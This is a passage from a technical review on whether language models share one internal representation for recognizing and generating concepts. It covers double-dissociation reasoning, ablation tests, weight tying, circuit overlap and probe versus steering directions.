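A double dissociation therefore cannot show whether a network has separate pathways or one representation with different read-outs. In the toy network described earlier, $u$ represents that a name is unfamiliar and $d$ triggers a refusal to name a capital. If a researcher cuts the connection from $u$ to $d$, the network still correctly classifies Norlandia as not a real country, but it names a capital. If the researcher instead cuts the connection from $u$ to the verdict on whether the country is real, the network classifies Norlandia as real but still refuses to name its capital. Together, the two cuts produce a perfect double dissociation, even though the network represents unfamiliarity only once.

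### Opposite failures from a single system

A pair of patients with opposite failures may not even show that each task has its own component. Suppose that one system handles two tasks. Slight damage reduces performance to 95% on the first task and 70% on the second, while heavy damage reduces it to 20% and 40%. A patient with slight damage then does better on the first task, and a patient with heavy damage does better on the second, although both have damage to the same system.

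The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice proposed a stricter criterion, which Davies explains. The first patient must do better than the second on one task and worse on the other. The imaginary pair doesn't meet this criterion, because the patient with slight damage is better at both tasks. A single system can't meet it either if damage only lowers performance and the patients differ only in how much damage they have.

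Damage can also differ in location, however. Suppose both tasks use the same two components, but one relies more on the first and the other more on the second. Partial damage to each component in turn can then produce a double dissociation that meets Shallice's criterion, even though neither task has a component to itself. Shallice also gave an example without distinct components. Two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field show a double dissociation, but nobody thinks each part of the field has its own visual system.

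David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) demonstrated a case of this kind in a neural network. Two patients with a severe reading disorder had shown opposite difficulties with concrete words, such as "bed", and abstract ones, such as "fact". Bullinaria reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) that one patient read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones, so the pair meets Shallice's criterion. Plaut's network learned to map the spelling of 40 words to their meaning and then to their sound. It had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. But concrete words had more features of meaning, so they gained more from a set of "clean-up" units, which correct an imprecise meaning, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections from spelling. Damage to the direct connections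 therefore mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete ones.

Bullinaria replies that the dispute with Plaut is largely about the meaning of "module", since the two damaged locations do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. A more substantial objection is that in a small network, a single unit may contribute so much to an output that it acts as a module by itself, and random damage then produces dissociations in any direction. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned the same task. Many connections in the smaller network, but very few in the larger one, contributed more to an output unit than the sum of all its inputs, so that losing one could change the answer completely. In simulations with Nick Chater, double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew, with irregular items failing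 before regular ones. According to the chapter, however, if some irregular items are much more frequent than the regular ones, damage spread across a whole network can still produce a double dissociation between them.

Chance may also produce an apparent double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that those in their single-route network were the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough copies of a network at random, a few will do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other, and a pair picked from the two extremes will look like a double dissociation. The same problem can arise in single-case studies of patients, because the most striking cases attract the most attention.

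Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated Plaut's test in a simpler network, with 51 units for spelling, 113 for meaning and no hidden layer. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged only the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies became worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some became worse at concrete words. Damage to a single set of connections can therefore cause opposite failures, which resolves the complaint about Plaut's two locations. The complaint about size still applies because this network is also small. The researchers also counted any copy that did worse on one kind of word, however slight the difference, so the exceptions may be the tails that Juola and Plunkett described.

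These simulations show that the inference can fail, but none of them compares reading with writing, so they don't show that it fails for those two abilities. Chater concluded in 2003 that double dissociation is unreliable as a general principle and that each case needs to be judged on its merits, together with other evidence.

### When the two tasks are not equally hard

The first explanation to consider for a gap in an undamaged model is that generation is harder than recognition. Choosing between two options is easier than finding the right token among tens of thousands, so a model with weak knowledge of a concept can pass a recognition test and fail a generation test even if it uses the same representation for both.

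Formal language theory provides a cleaner example because both tasks rely, by definition, on the same knowledge. That knowledge is a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings belong to a language. To generate a string, a program applies the rules until only words are left, and the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. To recognize a string, it must determine whether some sequence of rules could have produced it. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested phrases, *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* gives the work required by a standard recognition method as proportional to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. For the most general grammars, no method can determine in every case whether a string belongs to the language.

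Generation is easy when any valid string will do, but a program that has to express a given meaning or meet other constraints may face a problem as hard as recognition, or harder. Recognition is always constrained, because somebody else supplies the string. GPT-4's uneven results on stories and constrained sentences fit this pattern only loosely, because the pattern describes algorithms that must always be right, while a transformer does roughly the same amount of work for each token and makes mistakes.

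Opposite behaviour in the two tasks can even follow from one shared representation. When people listen to somebody with a limited command of the language, they rely less on the exact words and more on what the speaker probably meant. For example, they more often understand "the mother gave the candle the daughter" as a slip for "gave the candle to the daughter" if the speaker has a foreign accent. When they talk to such a person, they take more care over their own words. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) explains both effects with a single mental model of the conversation partner. If the partner's words are an unreliable guide to meaning, a listener should give them less weight, and a speaker should make the message easier to recover. This is a theory, and its predictions still need to be tested.

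### Three tests that failed

Saldaña Ulloa tested whether recognition and generation fail together in small open language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. A model counted as recognizing the correct form of a word if it gave that form a higher probability than a wrong competitor. It counted as generating the correct form if greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produced that form. Saldaña Ulloa tried three versions of the test and withdrew the results of all three.

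**One of the four outcomes, passing the generation test but failing the recognition test, was impossible.** Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet", where the target is "are" and the competitor is "is". The model gives "are" a probability of 0.30, "is" 0.10, "were" 0.45 and "and" 0.15. It passes the recognition test because "are" is more probable than "is", but fails the generation test because it writes "were". ("Were" is also grammatical, so this failure doesn't show whether the model knows the grammar.) For the model to pass the generation test, "are" would have to be more probable than every other token, including "is", so the model would also pass the recognition test. The table shows the results for other probabilities.

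| Target "are" | Competitor "is" | Strongest other token | Recognizes the target? | Generates the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | No | No |
| No possible values | | | No | Yes |

The missing outcome corresponds to pure alexia, in which a person can write but not read. The definitions rule out this outcome for any model, so its absence from the data is not evidence that generation depends on recognition.

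Longer words partly solve this problem. Suppose the target and the competitor each consist of two tokens. The model gives the target's first token a probability of 0.5 and the competitor's 0.4. The target's second token then has a probability of 0.4, the highest of any token in that position, while the competitor's second token would have a probability of 0.9 after its first. Greedy decoding writes the target, although the competitor is more probable overall, at 0.36 against 0.20. The missing outcome now occurs, but only because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. Suitable pairs were also scarce. In a set of 50 pairs made for the purpose, only one had two words of equal token length, with at least two tokens each, for both GPT-2 and Pythia.

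**The measure of selective damage mostly tracked total damage.** The second version imitated a study of brain injuries. Saldaña Ulloa removed one attention head, attention block or feed-forward block at a time and looked for components whose loss hurt one ability more than the other. This comparison required a common scale for the two kinds of damage. But most removals did little harm and a few did far more. In GPT-2, the largest damage to generation was more than a hundred times the median.

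If $x$ is the damage to recognition and $y$ the damage to generation, a natural measure of selectivity is $x - y$, and a natural measure of total damage is $x + y$. The two are related by

$$\text{cov}(x-y,\; x+y) = \text{var}(x) - \text{var}(y)$$

so they are uncorrelated only if both kinds of damage vary equally. Even after one careful rescaling, one variance was forty times the other. With a ratio of that size, and $x$ and $y$ otherwise unrelated, the correlation between "selectivity" and total damage would have a magnitude of 39/41, or about 0.95. The three measures that Saldaña Ulloa tried had correlations with total damage of between 0.88 and 0.97 in magnitude. They picked out the components whose removal broke the model most and labelled them selective.

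Ranking the components by each kind of damage and comparing the ranks removes this problem, because both sets of ranks have the same spread. The correlation with total damage fell to 0.01. However, a difference in ranks can't exceed 1 on the scale used, and chance alone produced differences of up to 0.96 among several hundred components, so no component could stand out.

The uneven damage is also relevant to Bullinaria's argument about size. Language models are much larger than the networks of the 1990s, but size only protects against accidental dissociations if the network doesn't depend too heavily on any single part. GPT-2 evidently does depend too heavily on some parts, although the comparison mixes single heads with whole blocks.

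**The two scores had a term in common.** In the third version, Saldaña Ulloa asked whether damage to recognition and damage to generation rise and fall together across components. Let $a$ be the log-probability of the target, $b$ that of the competitor and $c$ that of the most probable token. The scores were

$$\text{recognition} = a - b \qquad\qquad \text{generation} = a - c$$

In the example with the keys, the recognition score is $\ln 0.30 - \ln 0.10 = 1.10$, and the generation score is $\ln 0.30 - \ln 0.45 = -0.41$. Suppose that removing a component halves the probability of "are" to 0.15 and that the lost probability goes to "and". The recognition score falls to 0.41 and the generation score to −1.10. Both drop by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ because the probability of "are" is the only number that changed in either formula.

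Among components whose removal changed the model's predictions by similar amounts, damage to recognition and damage to generation had rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.48 in the three models tested. But changes in $a$ alone explained 96% of the variance in damage to generation and 57% of the variance in damage to recognition. After Saldaña Ulloa removed $a$ from both scores algebraically, the correlation was 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance. With a statistical correction for $a$ instead, the correlation was indistinguishable from chance.

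This doesn't show that the two abilities are independent. If a model used one representation of the concept for both, damage to that representation would probably lower the probability of the target, so the correction would remove the real effect along with the artefact. The test therefore provides no evidence for or against a shared representation.

Saldaña Ulloa also tried to avoid output scores by using encoder-decoder models, which have one stack of layers for the input and another for the output. The activity in the two stacks differed, as their design almost guarantees. Shuffling the tokens within each sentence, which destroys its grammar and meaning, changed the difference by only 0.02 on average across four models. The measured difference therefore had little to do with language, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew this result too.

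### How far the three results reach

The experiments used models without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and the largest Pythia model had only 1.4 billion parameters. The first and third problems follow from the definitions of the scores, so they don't depend on model size, although the percentages may differ in other models. The second problem depends on how unevenly the damage is distributed, which researchers would have to measure again in each new model.

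Saldaña Ulloa concludes more broadly that no pair of scores taken from a model's output can isolate recognition from generation. The argument supports this only for scores that come from the same next-token distribution. If a researcher asks for an answer in one prompt and asks whether that answer is correct in another, the scores come from two distributions, and every outcome is possible. ChatGPT rejected its own correct answer to 7 + 8, which is the supposedly missing outcome. Separate prompts also have drawbacks, since they differ in wording and difficulty, and the model still has to generate its verdict.

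The first score may also not have measured recognition. When the target is a single token, the model computes its probability from the preceding words, before the target has appeared in the input. The score therefore shows which of two forms the model is more likely to write, without requiring it to detect the target in text it reads. On this view, the three tests compared two measures of generation, which would explain why the measures were hard to separate.

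The paper's subtitle states that language models collapse the brain's separate systems for reading and writing into a single code. That claim is based on a comparison of the models' embedding and unembedding matrices, and the failed tests are not evidence for or against it.

### What a valid test needs

A valid test must be designed so that all four outcomes are possible. The recognition task should put the concept in the input, and the two scores should have no term in common. Both tasks should use the same concepts and be about equally hard, with room for scores to rise and fall. In Saldaña Ulloa's original materials, recognition was perfect on one set of items and generation failed completely on another, so combining the two sets could not show how the abilities relate.

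If the test damages the network, researchers should compare components whose removal does similar overall harm, and look for a pair that meets Shallice's criterion. They should also repeat the result with new items and new random choices, because the most extreme pair among hundreds will look selective by chance. If both abilities fail together, they may still depend on separate pathways. Davies notes that a brain injury can impair two abilities because separate components lie close together, and in a network, any large enough disruption will impair everything.

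It would help to try the test first on networks whose structure is known. Saldaña Ulloa suggests training a model with separate pathways for reading and writing. This could be compared with a second model, built so that both abilities pass through one state. If the test gives the same result on both, its result on an ordinary language model is little evidence for either design. Both designs can produce a double dissociation, so the test has to include interventions on the internal state that the abilities might share.

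### Using a known gap in the architecture

Another way to reason from errors is to start from a component that a model is known to lack. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing LLaVA 1.6, an open model that accepts images and writes text, with people who have aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People who name a picture have to choose a word and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA chooses words but has no stage that assembles sounds. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that damage to the model would reproduce patients' word-choice errors, but not their errors that depend on sound.

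They added random noise to the model's weights, one layer at a time, and had it name the 175 pictures of a standard clinical test, for a total of about 37 million attempts. They compared its errors with those of 88 patients who had taken the same test after a stroke. For each type of response, they checked whether the model gave it to the same pictures as the patients did. This is a stricter test than comparing overall rates, because a model could match the patients' rate of each error while making those errors on different pictures.

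Before looking at the patients' data, they predicted a match for correct answers, errors related in meaning (such as "dog" for "cat"), errors related in both meaning and sound, and unrelated words. They predicted no match for real words that only sound similar (such as "mat" for "cat") or for invented words unlike the target. They made no firm prediction for invented words that resemble the target or for failures to respond. All four expected matches appeared, as did matches for the two undecided types, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations for the two types predicted not to match were 0.11 and 0.08, neither distinguishable from zero. Rarity doesn't explain the difference, since errors related only in meaning were less common than errors related only in sound (2.7% against 6.3%) but still matched.

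The boundary is less sharp than it appears from these numbers. The confidence interval for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46) overlaps the one for errors like "mat" (−0.04 to 0.26). With noise in one layer, the correlation for errors like "mat" reached 0.27. Four smaller models also tended to name the same pictures correctly as the patients did, but Yang and colleagues had run these models with different software and so couldn't use them to test the division between types of error. The matches may arise partly because some pictures are hard for any system.

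The study compares two stages of generation, so it provides no evidence about whether recognition and generation share a representation, but its method could be adapted to test this. In a network built so that both abilities pass through one state, adding noise to that state should make the same concepts fail in both tasks, while adding noise to a later step that serves only one task should not affect the other. Concepts that are rare in the training data would tend to fail in both tasks whether or not the two tasks share a state, so the test would have to compare concepts that are equally common.

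## What do shared weights force, and what do they leave free?

A language model uses the same weights to judge text and to write it, so it might represent each concept only once. The argument for this seems strongest under weight tying, where the embedding and the unembedding are the same matrix.

### One matrix at both ends

Let $e_t$ be the vector that the matrix stores for token $t$. A tied model scores $t$ as the next token by

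$$\text{score}(t) = e_t \cdot \text{LN}(h_L)$$

Weight tying forces recognition and generation to share a direction for single tokens. To write "Paris", a model with tied weights has to move its final vector towards the vector it looks up when it reads "Paris".

A model without any layers shows how little this settles. Its final vector would be $e_x$, the vector of the last token it read, and, rescaling aside, the score of $t$ would be $e_t \cdot e_x$. This product is the same in either order, so "Francisco" would score as high after "San" as "San" would after "Francisco". The layers have to break this symmetry. With them, the score becomes

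$$e_t \cdot e_x + \sum_i e_t \cdot \Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is what the $i$-th attention or feed-forward block adds to the stream. Tying fixes the token vectors at both ends but places no restriction on what the blocks add. A middle layer can store a concept in a direction unlike any token's vector, and a later layer can convert it into a direction that raises the right token's score.

Tying also applies only to tokens. The matrix has no entry for "this name is unfamiliar", so it doesn't determine how a model represents that Norlandia is unfamiliar. The Gemma model that named capitals for invented countries has tied embeddings.

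Weight tying became standard after two 2017 papers showed that it saved parameters and improved the recurrent networks of the time (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, 2026). The saving matters most in small models. The input and output embedding matrices, which the Pythia models keep separate, together hold 73% of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only 9% in Pythia-2.8B. Many smaller models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, still tie their embeddings, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B do not (*Kronecker Embeddings*, 2026).

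### Generation shapes the shared matrix

A tied matrix serves two purposes, and Lopardo and colleagues asked which one shapes it more. They used two versions of the open model OLMo-1B, which its developers had trained once with tied embeddings and once with separate ones. For each pair of matrices, they measured the average cosine similarity between their vectors for the same token. They measured it for the original matrices, after the best rotation of one onto the other, and after the best linear map, which can also stretch the space.

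| Matrices compared | As they stand | After rotation | After linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output, same untied model | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |

The tied matrix resembled the untied model's output matrix much more than its input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the gradients, which determine how each weight changes to reduce the prediction error. When they retrained the tied model from scratch, about 70% of the gradient signal to the shared matrix during the first 1,000 steps came from its use at the output.

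To test whether this imbalance was the cause, they multiplied the signal from the input side by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small, and each version was trained only once. The two original OLMo models were also trained on different versions of a dataset, although in two other pairs of models the tied matrix was also closer to the output side.

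A tied model therefore starts processing its input with vectors that training has shaped mainly for generation, which may be a disadvantage. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear translator that predicts a model's final output from its activity at each layer. At the input, the translator's error was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap narrowed in later layers, and the researchers acknowledge that those layers may compensate for any disadvantage at the input.

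### What untied models learn

The table's first row shows a model that learns separate input and output matrices. Both matrices belong to the same residual stream, so their directions can be compared directly. The average cosine between a token's input vector and its output vector is 0.012, about what two unrelated directions would give. In this model, the direction that "Paris" contributes when the model reads it is almost unrelated to the direction that makes the model write "Paris". After a rotation, the similarity rises to 0.440, so the two matrices arrange the vocabulary in partly similar ways but orient it differently.

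Saldaña Ulloa made a similar comparison to support the claim that language models collapse reading and writing into one code. The "entanglement index" combines four measures:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tilde{c} + (1-r) + \tilde{\theta} + \tilde{o}\right)$$

$c$ is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of distances between tokens in the two matrices. The residual $r$ is the mismatch left after rotating one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible, $\theta$ is the average cosine between a token's two vectors after that rotation, and $o$ is the share of each token's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both matrices. Saldaña Ulloa rescales each measure so that 0 corresponds to two random, untrained matrices and 1 to a tied model, whose two matrices are identical.

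Six untied Pythia models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had similarity scores between 0.23 and 0.35. Shuffling which vector belongs to which token removed most of the similarity, so it depends on individual tokens. In Pythia-160M, the shuffle reduced the average cosine from 0.454 to 0.094 and the share of common neighbours from 45% to almost zero. Saldaña Ulloa describes the result as one coupled code that falls well short of identity, and reports no clear trend with model size. But the share of common neighbours, which is one part of the averaged score, rose steadily from 16% in the smallest model to 59% in the largest.

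The index can't show that recognition and generation share a representation, partly because all four measures ignore rotation. Two matrices with the same arrangement of token vectors would score 1 even if every token's input vector were at a right angle to its output vector. A later component that looks for a concept in one direction would then miss it in the other.

Second, random matrices set too low a floor, because two systems that learn separately from similar text may arrive at similar arrangements without sharing any weights. In the OLMo results, after a linear map, the output matrix of one model was more similar to the tied matrix of a separately trained model (0.719) than to its own model's input matrix (0.574). A better floor would be the similarity between one model's input matrix and the output matrix of another model trained separately on the same text.

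The index does show how the relation between the two matrices changes during training. In Pythia-160M, they first became more alike and then partly specialized, with their CKA rising from 0.015 at the start to 0.494 at step 4,000, then falling to 0.210 by the last step, 143,000. Final values range from 0.182 to 0.353 across models, so the drop in this one may be larger than usual.

Most of the movement came from the output matrix, which ended about 3.2 times as far from its starting values as the input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues first reported this asymmetry. Saldaña Ulloa found a ratio between 3.2 and 3.4 in every tenth of the vocabulary, from the rarest tokens to the most common, which suggests that common tokens were not distorting the average. Such a distortion was possible because an input vector changes only when its token occurs in the text, while the output vectors of all tokens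 change at every step. The asymmetry was less persistent in the Pythia-1B model that Lopardo and colleagues followed. By the end of training, both its matrices had turned far from their starting directions, with cosines of 0.21 for the output and 0.32 for the input.

### The argument that one stream forces sharing

The embedding matrices act only at the two ends of the network, but Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make an argument in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that also covers the middle. They argue that because some components read the residual stream with a fixed linear map, a concept must occupy the same directions in every context where such a component can read it.

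Suppose $f$ is the concept "France", which is present both when a text contains the word and when it mentions "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Let $h(c)$ be the activity in context $c$ and $W$ the linear map. Reading the concept linearly means that some fixed combination $\phi$ of the map's outputs gives its value in every context:

$$\phi^\top W h(c) = g(f(c))$$

where $g$ turns the concept's value into a number. With $w = W^\top \phi$, the left side is simply $w \cdot h(c)$. If two contexts express the concept equally, then

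$$w \cdot \left(h(c_1) - h(c_2)\right) = 0$$

The two states can differ only at right angles to $w$, so they agree along $w$ itself, however different the wording.

The proof assumes that layers add to the residual stream, that the same parameters apply at every position, that attention passes on information through linear maps, and that the unembedding is linear. Standard transformers meet these conditions, apart from the rescaling. The proof also assumes that the concept can be read along one fixed direction $w$ in every context. The conclusion depends mostly on this last assumption, because if such a direction exists, it follows almost immediately that the concept has a stable component along it.

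Even if the assumption holds, the result applies separately to each component that reads the concept. A head that contributes to verdicts may read "France" along one direction, while the unembedding reads it along another. In the toy network with $u$ and $d$, the theorem holds separately for the verdict and the refusal. The theorem requires recognition and generation to share a direction only if the same component reads the concept for both.

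Some components read activity nonlinearly. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96, and replaced its unembedding with a small nonlinear network. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activity reached only about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe also succeeded. A nonlinear reader therefore allows linear structure but doesn't require it. In ordinary transformers, a nonlinear operation determines which positions each attention head draws on, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not hold for concepts used for this purpose.

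They recorded language models' activity as the models read country names and sentences that described the same countries without naming them. In 91.5% of the attention heads of Llama 3 8B, a name's vector was closer to descriptions of its own country than to those of other countries. This supports a common direction across wordings in recognition, but it does not test generation.

A readable direction doesn't guarantee the right output. In the Mistral model, the researchers used directions taken from the names to sort descriptions into five countries, and the best single head got 81% right. When they instead chose the country whose name the model gave the highest probability, they got 34% right. The true gap is probably smaller, because they reported the best of many heads and their way of adding up token probabilities penalizes longer names.

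### The same weights can run different computations

Whether a component helps a network both recognize and generate a concept depends on the input as well as the weights. A neuron contributes little when the pattern it detects is absent from its input, and an attention head draws on different positions in different texts. A network can therefore use different parts to judge whether something is an example of a concept and to produce an example. Researchers have measured how often two tasks rely on the same parts, but mostly for other pairs of tasks.

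An early study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), found that GPT-2 Medium used many of the same attention heads for two different tasks. In one, the model had to continue "Robert gave a ring to" with the name of the other person in the story. In the other, it had to give the colour of one of three objects on a table. Of the 32 heads most important to the two tasks, 25 were used in both. In each task, some heads detected a repeated word, and later heads copied a word from the text.

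The main difference was in certain middle heads, which suppressed the wrong name in the naming task but sent an unhelpful signal in the colour task. Making four heads behave as they did in the naming task raised accuracy on colours from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads already worked and needed only a better signal, which is the kind of repair the read-out hypothesis predicts. But reuse isn't automatic. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit for comparing years had essentially nothing in common with the naming circuit.

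In larger models and across more tasks, overlap was usually low. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied ten tasks in five models, including matching verbs to subjects and recalling capitals. For each task, they found the smallest set of connections that preserved 85% of performance when every other connection carried activity from a different prompt. These circuits contained about 0.7% to 3% of the connections, and the median overlap between two circuits (Jaccard index) was 0.11. Two random sets of 2% would overlap by about 0.01, so the circuits overlap much more than chance would produce, but most of their connections differ.

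Hanna and colleagues also tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. Circuits for grammatical tasks performed other grammatical tasks better than tasks such as recalling facts, even though their connections overlapped only slightly more with each other (a median of 0.15). Nikankin and colleagues also found that two circuits can be more alike in what they do than in which parts they use.

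The size of the overlap also depends on which units researchers count. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. When the units were individual neurons, the overlap was close to zero for almost every pair of tasks. Two tasks can both need a feed-forward block while relying on different neurons in it. Ablation supports this explanation. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

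The circuit found also depends on the search method. When the same study used two methods to find the circuit of heads and blocks for one task, the two circuits overlapped by only 0.23, less than the circuits that a single method found for two different tasks. A task may not have a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found that the circuit for one variant often failed on the other.

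The study closest to a comparison of recognition and generation varies only the form of the answer. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) asked models for the same judgement as a rating and as a category. Given two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake, Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. On a grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed in this model served both forms of answer, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only categories. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that models compute a judgement in shared middle and late layers, then convert it into an answer using parts specific to each format.

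This structure matches the read-out hypothesis, but both forms of answer are verdicts, so the study doesn't test whether the shared part would also help a model produce an example. The shared part may also be involved in more than judgment. In Gemma-3-12B, ablating it cut accuracy on a set of medical questions from 79% to 18%, while ablating random parts of the same size cut it to 56% on average. In the other four models, ablating the shared part generally did no more damage to factual knowledge than random ablation did.

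### Two pathways in one set of weights

A transformer can apply the same weights to every token and still judge and write text through completely separate pathways. Suppose one network has learned to judge text and another to write it, and each has a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. An engineer can combine them into a single transformer with a stream of 2,000 numbers. The first network's components use only the first thousand, the second's use only the rest, and every weight between the two halves is zero. Rescaling needs some adjustment, and a final step has to select which half controls the output based on the prompt. The combined model computes each concept twice, once in each half, even though all tokens share one set of weights. Tied embeddings don't prevent this, because each token's vector can hold one part for each half.

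The opposite design, with one state and two read-outs, also fits in one set of weights. Training puts some pressure on a model to use this design, because storing a concept twice takes up space that could hold something else. Saurez and colleagues similarly argue that tokens with related meanings have to share directions in Pythia-1B, which has about 50,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions. But the pressure to save space applies to everything a model learns, and measured circuits still differ widely in how much they share.

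If two prompts lead to the same activity at every position, shared weights guarantee that everything the model computes from that activity will also be the same. But judging a concept and producing it may lead to different activity, depending on what a particular model has learned. Neither the model's architecture nor a comparison of its embedding matrices can show whether the activity is the same.

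## Is the direction that detects a concept the one that produces it?

A concept's detection direction and steering direction can differ even when both belong to one representation. This makes the angle between them hard to interpret, although it is easy to compute.

### One concept, two vectors

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) derived this for the last step of a language model. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the final vector after the text $x$, and let $\gamma(y)$ be the unembedding vector of the word $y$. The word's score is then $\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)$.

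A concept here is something that can change in the output while everything else stays the same. Changing male to female, for example, turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". If differences such as $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ all point the same way, their common direction is the concept's measurement vector $\bar\gamma$. It works as a probe because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal $\alpha\,\lambda \cdot \bar\gamma$ for some positive number $\alpha$.

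The intervention vector $\bar\lambda$ describes a change in the context instead. It is the direction in which the final vector moves when a text changes in this one respect, as from "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England". For a concept $W$ and any concept $Z$ that can vary independently of it,

$$\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

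Adding $\bar\lambda_W$ therefore makes the concept more likely in the output and leaves the others alone.

A vocabulary of four words shows why the measurement vector differs from the vector that produces the concept. Suppose "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "King" at (1, 1) and "Queen" at (2, 1). The measurement vector for male to female is (1, 0), and the one for capitalization is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the final vector raises the scores of both "queen" and "King" by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the score of "queen" by 1 and leaves the score of "King" unchanged. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, −1) are 45 degrees apart, even though this model contains only one distinction between male and female.

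Park and colleagues relate the two vectors through a causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which independent concepts are at right angles. They assume that learning one concept from a randomly chosen word (that it is French, say) reveals nothing about an independent one (that it refers to a woman). They can then use

$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \bar\gamma' \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\lambda = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$$

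where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. In the four-word example, the second formula turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), which has the direction of (1, −1).

One can also choose coordinates, $g = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\gamma$ and $l = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}\lambda$, in which the measurement and intervention vectors coincide. Every prediction stays the same because $l \cdot g = \lambda \cdot \gamma$. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't determine the angle between the two vectors in the original coordinates.

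On this account, two vectors belong to the same representation if a fixed map, the same for all concepts, takes one to the other. If the map could differ for each concept, the requirement would rule out little, because for any two vectors with a positive dot product, some inner product gives a map from one to the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions, is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

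Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 2023 model LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, differences between matched words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words. When the prompt was "Long live the", adding the male-to-female intervention vector made "queen" the most probable next word. In a separate test, adding the vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "King" more likely relative to "king".

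The theory doesn't cover the middle layers, where most probing and steering takes place. Its measurement vector also predicts the model's next word, which is closer to generation than to recognition. The French-to-Spanish vector, built from output words, did distinguish French from Spanish in Wikipedia passages that the model had read. But a model that has just read Spanish is also about to write Spanish, so the result doesn't separate recognition from generation.

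In a follow-up, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call it a "type mismatch" to add a probe to a model's activity, because a probe is a rule for turning activity into a score and not a displacement of that activity. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe $\beta$ to the average word vector that the model predicts:

$$\phi(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma \mid \lambda], \qquad \phi(\lambda_t) = \phi(\lambda_0) + t\beta$$

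Of all final vectors with a given probe score, dual steering reaches the one that changes the model's predictions least. For a small step, the change in $\lambda$ is proportional to $\text{Cov}_\lambda(\gamma)^{-1}\beta$, which is the 2023 formula with each word weighted by its current probability. The right steering direction for a given probe therefore varies with the context. In one test, Gemma-3-4B was steered towards third-person verbs after the words "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe directly also promoted the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

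### Why the best detector differs from the mean difference

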